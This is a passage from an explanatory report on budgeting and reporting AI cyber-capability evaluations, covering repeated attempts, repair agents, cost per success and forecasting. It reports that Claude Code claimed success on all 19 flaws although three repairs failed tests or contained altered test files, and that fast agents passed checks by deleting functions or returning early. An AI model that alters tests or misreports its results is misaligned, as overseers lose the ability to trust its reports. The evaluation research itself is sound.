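If each of *k* independent attempts has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 20 attempts with a 5% chance each, that is 64%. This is the best argument for running many agents at once, because a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can still be more likely than not to succeed at least once over many attempts.

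The calculation assumes that the model has the same 5% chance of solving every task on each attempt. If it instead succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts solve only 44% of tasks. No number of attempts can solve more than 50%, because every attempt fails on the same half.

Kim, Min and colleagues observed both effects when they ran Team Atlanta's five repair agents on 92 flaws from the competition's wider collection. Repeating one agent brought quick gains that had mostly levelled off by the fifth run. After five runs each, the two best agents together had repaired 84 flaws, and all five had repaired 87. If the agents' failures had been independent, the chance that all five would fail on a given flaw would have been about 1 in 36,000, but all five failed on five of the 92 flaws.

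Using different agents protected the system against breakdowns. In the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool would not start, and another hit a provider's rate limit, but the remaining agents kept working. The system tried its preferred agents first and used others only if those failed. In a later test, the first choice produced 91% of the successful repairs, so running every agent on every flaw would mostly have paid for duplicate repairs.

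Extra attempts also help only if the system can reliably recognise success. A crash shows that it has found a bug, but repairs are harder to check, and more attempts create more chances for a wrong repair to pass.

During development, Kim, Min and colleagues found that when all agents ran in parallel and the system accepted the first repair to pass its checks, the accepted repairs tended to come from fast agents that removed a function or made it return early. Test quality also mattered in the final. Of the repairs that passed the system's checks, 27 of 28 were correct for the planted flaws, compared with only 4 of 14 for other flaws, which the projects' tests did not cover well.

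### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used recorded runs by six models to compare one long run with ten short runs, each given a tenth of the long run's token budget. They estimated how often the long run would succeed and how often at least one of the short runs would. The last column gives the total budget at which the ten short runs overtook the long one.

| Test | Total budget in tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Overtaken at |
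|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two question-answering tests, where a model has no tools and little earlier work to build on. On the other three tests, which give the model a working environment, the gain was small and appeared only when each short run had between about 500,000 and 3 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs, though that test had only 12 problems.

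None of the five tests involves hacking. Splitting a token budget across several runs can hurt results on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens each would all have failed to complete it.

Searching a large codebase differs from solving a single exercise because each agent can search a different part. The finalists ran thousands of short searches across many harnesses and kinds of flaw, so these were only partly repeated attempts at the same task. Giving one agent a longer run at one exercise therefore does not reproduce how the finalists spent their money.

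### Simple agents with newer models

Stronger models have reduced the need for specially designed repair agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports tests of ten combinations of ordinary coding tools and models on the same 63 planted flaws. The tools ran with default settings and no special instructions. For each flaw, each combination received a proof of the flaw and had up to three tries, with the error message provided after a failed try.

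The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the 2025 figure counts flaws repaired in any of three runs, while each 2026 combination had only one run. A single off-the-shelf agent could repair slightly more of the planted flaws than all seven finalists together repaired in the competition, though the finalists had to find the flaws first.

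The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved results, while switching tools usually changed the number of repairs by only a few. Models often did no better with their developer's own tool than with GitHub's Copilot, which works with models from several companies. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

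*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested different designs with the same model on 19 Java flaws from the competition. It counted a repair as successful if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The token figures below are medians over successful repairs, calculated from the paper's results for 17 of the 19 flaws.

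| Design, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flaws repaired | Median tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16 | 179,000 |
| One specialised agent | 13 | 95,000 |
| Fixed sequence of steps | 10 | 37,000 |
| Several specialised agents | 8 | 111,000 |

The general-purpose tool did best, and the most elaborate design, which used several agents, did worst. When the three specialised designs used GPT-5 instead, each repaired 12 or 13 flaws, so the multi-agent design may have done poorly only with one particular model. A lead of three flaws out of 19 could also be due to chance.

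Claude Code's success came partly from spending. Its median repair used about twice as many tokens as the single specialised agent's and about five times as many as the fixed sequence's. It also wrote its own scripts to explore the code, while the specialised agents had to work with the search tools their designers provided.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the tests themselves, three of the repaired programs failed them or contained altered test files. Specialised designs repaired two of those three flaws. On one of those two, Claude Code had stopped before checking its repair against every proof, so repairing it required better checking rather than a larger budget.

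Elaborate designs can still do better on hard cases. *Prism* (2026) describes a repair system that divides the work among several teams of agents. It reports that the system fixed 77 of 92 competition flaws, at least 27 percentage points more than any system it was compared with. On 21 flaws where the code to be changed did not appear in the crash report, it fixed 13 and led the others by at least 24 percentage points. Fixing those flaws requires searching the codebase, so a well-designed search method can help more.

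Checking repairs remains the weak point of every design. In Team Atlanta's test, about 20% to 40% of the repairs that passed all automatic checks were wrong, depending on the combination. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behavior. Many other wrong repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

The team added a small step in which another agent received several repairs of the same flaw and chose the best. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices were nearly always better than the repairs of any single agent. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

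### The winning system with a $50 model budget

These comparisons all concern repair. The closest test for discovery is in *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which moved the bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system from more than 20 cloud machines to a single computer. *OSS-CRS* ran them on eight open-source projects, with 16 processor cores, 24 hours and at most $50 of model calls for each. That model budget equals the average cost of five AISI attempts at a hacking task.

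The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed another, and not yet replied about the other six. Each project had about 2% of the core-hours that Team Atlanta had planned per project in the final, and at most 9% of the money the team had spent on models. At 7 cents per core-hour, the whole search cost at most about $620, or $62 per bug.

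Much of the original system was unnecessary for this. The researchers left out a component that calculates inputs from a program's logical conditions, which had contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the competition. They also removed the software that managed the cloud machines. Adapting each part took between one and just over four person-days, and the main search methods barely changed.

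Fuzzers also remained in use. After the final, Team Atlanta concluded that "AI alone isn't enough" and that conventional program analysis was still essential. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but still see a use for conventional tools because models hallucinate and give different answers from run to run. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Claude Mythos Preview points towards simpler designs, since it found an old and serious flaw with little more than one agent per file, though the search cost up to $20,000.

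Chin and colleagues found ten bugs, which shows that the winning design can work at an evaluator's level of model spending. They did not report a run on the same eight projects with fuzzing alone or with a larger budget, so it is unclear how many of the bugs needed a model, or how many more the system would have found with another $500 per project.

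## How should an evaluator choose and report a budget?

An evaluator has to decide how the score will be used before choosing a budget, because a limit that suits a comparison of two models can be far too low for estimating what an attacker could do. The remaining work is mostly calculating what each extra success costs, what a run of failures rules out, and what the whole test will cost.

### What is the score for?

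To compare models, an evaluator needs to give them all the same budget, scaffold and number of attempts. The budget also has to be low enough that the best model sometimes fails. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets, because a single low budget can understate the newer models' lead.

To find the most a model can do, the evaluator has to keep raising the inference budget until further increases produce no new successes. If the success rate is still rising when the evaluator runs out of money, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

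To estimate what an attacker could do, the evaluator should start from the attacker's money, time and number of tries. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should write down their assumptions about the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use test methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, for example by adjusting how much computing a model may use on a task.

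Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* explains why two attackers with the same budget may call for different tests. A criminal group that attacks many systems can tolerate frequent failures, so the average cost of a success matters most. A state agency that targets one well-defended system may get only a few tries before someone notices, so each try needs a high chance of success. An evaluator could represent the criminal group with many attempts under a total spending limit, and the agency with one or two very long attempts. In both cases, Irregular advises adding a margin for attackers with better tools than the evaluator's.

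### Where is cost per success lowest?

AISI suggests calculating Irregular's measure, cost per success, at a series of budgets and finding where it is lowest. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so the cost of all the failed runs is spread over a few successes. As the budget grows, more runs succeed and the cost per success falls. It rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake, or to tasks the model cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks.

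In this invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and a million tokens cost $1. An attempt stops when it succeeds. For simplicity, every success comes exactly at one of the limits listed.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 million | 10 | $199 | $19.90 | $11 |
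| 5 million | 30 | $469 | $15.60 | $13.50 |
| 10 million | 40 | $819 | $20.50 | $35 |
| 50 million | 45 | $3,219 | $71.50 | $480 |

The average cost per success keeps falling as long as each added success costs less than the average so far, so it is lowest at 5 million tokens. But suppose the last five successes all came on one task that no shorter run had solved. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million tokens would report that task as unsolved, even though ten attempts at it cost $500 and produced five successes, or $100 each, which many attackers could afford. The budget with the lowest average cost across a mixed set of tasks mainly reflects the easier ones, so it is a poor choice for finding the hardest task a model can solve.

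Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash up to $2.10 for each attempt at a Cybench task, and it succeeded 86.4% of the time. Under a limit of $0.80, the same runs would have succeeded 76.1% of the time, and the cost per success would have fallen from about 48 cents to 34 cents. (They report $1.45 and $1.03, three times as much, because they divide the cost of three attempts at every task by the average number of tasks solved.) The lower limit would have saved $18, but it would have missed 12 successes that cost about $1.50 each and lowered the measured success rate by ten percentage points.

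The rising part of the curve can be steep. In one of Irregular's challenges, the model had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. The successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average run cost $40.18 because failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. The cost per success was therefore $965. If every success had come within the first $10 of spending, a $10 limit would have cut that figure to about $240.

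Such estimates can rest on very few successes. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but a 4.16% success rate matches one success in 24 runs. If there were only 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000. An evaluator should check how many successes a dip in the curve is based on before using it to choose a limit.

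### What do failures rule out?

If every attempt fails, the evaluator cannot calculate a cost per success, but can still work out a lower bound. After *n* independent failures, the highest success probability that the results leave open, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five attempts this is 45%. If each attempt costs $10, five failures rule out only an expected cost per success below about $22.

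With many attempts, the formula is close to 3/*n*. To show that attackers could not expect to succeed for a given sum, an evaluator must therefore spend about three times that sum on the task without a success. Ruling out an expected cost below $1,000 would take about 300 failed runs at $10 each, or $3,000 for a single task. The result applies only to attackers who use the same model, scaffold and limit per run.

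Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent on each unsolved task. Failing after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that a model can't solve a task than giving up after $2.

### The bill for a full evaluation

Running one model five times on each of 71 tasks costs about $3,550 at AISI's average of about $10 a run. The same 355 runs would cost $7,100 at $20 each, the upper end of Irregular's average for most hard challenges, and $21,300 at $60 each, AISI's maximum.

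These sums are not unusual for tests of agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of 517 software tasks, as $641 to $2,270, depending on the model. Five passes would cost about $3,200 to $11,400.

Cost estimates for cyber ranges depend heavily on how the estimator prices tokens. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts one run on an AISI range at $3,000 to $5,000. It multiplies the limit of 100 million tokens by a single price of $30 or $50 per million, so, like Breunig's estimate, it ignores the discount on reread tokens. The same run would cost $120 at $1.20 per million, which is about the most that AISI's full-length capture-the-flag runs would have cost per million tokens. The recorded medians for the two Astra models on the harder Zero Energy range, $168 and $429, are much closer to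 $120 than to $3,000. At those medians, ten attempts cost about $1,700 to $4,300.

Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on its search of OpenBSD, more than five times the evaluation's $3,550 bill. The difference per target is much larger, because the evaluator spreads the $3,550 over 71 tasks, or $50 each, while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one. At $10 a run, $20,000 buys 2,000 attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who makes five attempts has a 0.5% chance of discovering that the task is possible.

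Some real attacks need a far smaller budget. When AISI tested the security of one of its own computing environments, a model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, though experienced engineers also had to pick out the important reports.

Time can limit an evaluation as much as money does. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with new models before release, while computing costs are rising sharply. An evaluator with only a week cannot do many 40-hour runs in sequence and needs enough machines to do them in parallel.

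### What should a report include?

AISI wants evaluators to publish the whole curve of success against budget instead of a single score, which costs almost nothing extra once the long runs are complete. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve are useful, since the low end indicates what attackers with few resources could do and the high end indicates what well-funded attackers could do. Using long runs to estimate success at smaller budgets is most reliable when the agents do not know their limit, as in Kassianik and colleagues' tests.

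AISI also asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, time and money. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the scaffold can change the cost per success by more than a factor of ten. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ten vulnerability-finding tasks with several scaffolds. With OpenCode, a general coding tool, the model solved all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. With the scaffold from Cybench, it solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success.

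Evaluators who follow the recommendation to compare models at matched budgets still have to choose which unit to match. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash with the $0.80 limit both succeeded about 76% of the time. Opus averaged 24 tool calls per attempt and cost $95 in total, while DeepSeek averaged 96 calls and cost $30. A limit on steps would have favoured Opus, and a tight limit on dollars would have favoured DeepSeek. An evaluator can deal with this by publishing one curve in tokens and another in dollars.

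A useful report would therefore give:

- every limit on a run, and which tokens count towards it;
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is their average or the best of them;
- the scaffold, its method of compaction, and any feedback the agent received;
- the success curve, and the share of runs that ended at the limit;
- the cost in tokens and in dollars, with the date of the prices;
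- the total spent on each task that the model never solved.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops helping a model solve new tasks. This would save money once results level off, but they can improve again at higher budgets. In the invented example, no run succeeds between 10 million and 50 million tokens. An evaluator who doubled the limit from 10 million to 20 million and then to 40 million would see no gain and might stop just before the model solved its hardest task. A cheap safeguard is to run a few unsolved tasks at several times the chosen limit. The evaluator also has to repeat the check for each new model, since a budget that was enough for one generation may be too small for the next.

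### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

AISI hopes to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and has suggested extending the success curve beyond the budgets tested. Extending it as a straight line could overestimate or underestimate those results. *When Agents Slow Down* tracked agents on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in budget eventually shrank, so a line fitted to the steepest part of the curve would have overestimated results at higher budgets. A straight line would likely underestimate results on AISI's range "The Last Ones", because a line fitted to the completion rates below 30 million tokens would have stayed at zero.

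Forecasting the results of more attempts is easier in principle, because each attempt has the same limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that success probabilities vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its method fits the distribution to the number of successes on each task, then calculates the expected share of tasks with at least one success in *k* attempts. The paper also recommends making more attempts at the hardest tasks, because easy ones provide little information about rare successes. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from earlier methods when checked against 10,000 attempts per task.

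The weakness is the assumed distribution. The two sets of tasks described earlier have the same 5% average success rate, but in one set every task has a 5% rate, while in the other half the tasks have a 10% rate and half have zero. An evaluator can't distinguish the sets with one attempt per task. With two attempts, the model would solve 0.25% of tasks twice in the first set and 0.5% in the second. Evaluators can learn more about the distribution by running more attempts per task, but not by adding tasks with the same number of attempts.

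Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, measured how much this matters on mathematics and programming problems. With 16 attempts per problem, they asked what share of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000. Even with an unlimited number of problems, the data left that share uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the problems. They also give a simple bound. If a share *u* of tasks is unsolved after *n* attempts, the unsolved share after *k* attempts lies between

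*u*^(*k*/*n*) and *u*.

If 40% of tasks are unsolved after five attempts, the unsolved share after 50 attempts could be anywhere from 0.01% to 40%, even ignoring sampling error. The full counts of successes narrow this range, sometimes greatly. Singh and Singh want evaluators to present forecasts like Kazdan and colleagues' separately from direct measurements and to show the range that the data allow.

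Other methods try to make the runs themselves cheaper. Shi and colleagues trained a program on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new run would succeed, and stopped the run once its confidence in the prediction was high enough. On three benchmarks that don't involve hacking, this saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. A saving of a quarter would reduce the $3,550 bill to about $2,700. The method may not work on every benchmark, since a similar one in *Divergent Paths* (2026) did well on two benchmarks but little better than chance on a third.

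Early stopping is especially risky when successes are rare. If 2% of runs on a hard task succeed, a program that always predicts failure is right 98% of the time, but it would stop every successful run early. *StopLoss* (2026) uses a better measure than accuracy, the cost per remaining success, which accounts for successes lost to early stopping. A program trained on older models may also stop runs from which a newer model would recover.

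An evaluator could also test fewer tasks, but choosing them well is difficult. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites research in which most methods of selecting a subset of tasks rarely beat random sampling when the new model was stronger than the earlier ones. One newer method did beat random sampling in that case.

van Adrichem and colleagues take a different approach and give models part of the solution, so that even weak models score above zero. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this reduced the median error in forecasting larger models' scores from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The forecasts concern larger models, not larger budgets. But the researchers suggest that an agent could start from partway through a successful run, which would let an evaluator test the late stages of a range without paying for the early ones. Success from there would not prove that the agent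 could complete the whole attack, since it might never have reached that point by itself.

### The case for a fixed budget

The best reason to keep a low fixed limit, as AISI does for its time horizons, is to keep results comparable. But an evaluator can also do this by reporting results at the old limit alongside results at larger budgets. AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

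Measuring the longer curve takes more tokens, because a failed run that continues to 50 million tokens uses 20 times as many as one that stops at 2.5 million. A developer who tests a new version every week may reasonably use the low limit for most versions and save the long runs for release decisions.

Even attackers with little money can afford to exceed a low token limit. At AISI's prices, 2.5 million tokens cost about $3 at most, while Irregular considers attacks costing $100 or even $1,000 affordable for non-state groups with limited resources. Such a group could pay for dozens of short attempts or a much longer one, and it could also choose a cheaper model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks and cost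 much less to run. An evaluator interested in attackers with little money should therefore set a total spending limit and test which combination of model, run length and number of attempts achieves the most within it.

When token prices change, a dollar limit no longer allows the same usage as a token limit. The table starts at an average price of $1 per million tokens, where the two limits are equivalent.

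| Average price per million tokens | Cost of 50 million tokens | Tokens that $50 buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $100 | 25 million |
| $1 | $50 | 50 million |
| $0.50 | $25 | 100 million |
| $0.10 | $5 | 500 million |

If token prices fall tenfold, an evaluator who keeps a token limit that used to cost $50 will be testing what $5 can buy, although attackers may still have $50 to spend. An evaluator who keeps the dollar limit will still be testing what attackers can afford, but part of any rise in the score will come from cheaper tokens rather than a better model. A newer model can also cost more per token than the last, and then a fixed sum buys fewer tokens.

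An evaluator should stop runs at a high token limit and record fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately. The evaluator can then replot results against dollar cost whenever prices change and mark what a given attacker could afford. If the runs had stopped at a dollar limit, the evaluator would have to pay for new ones to learn what the same money buys at lower prices.
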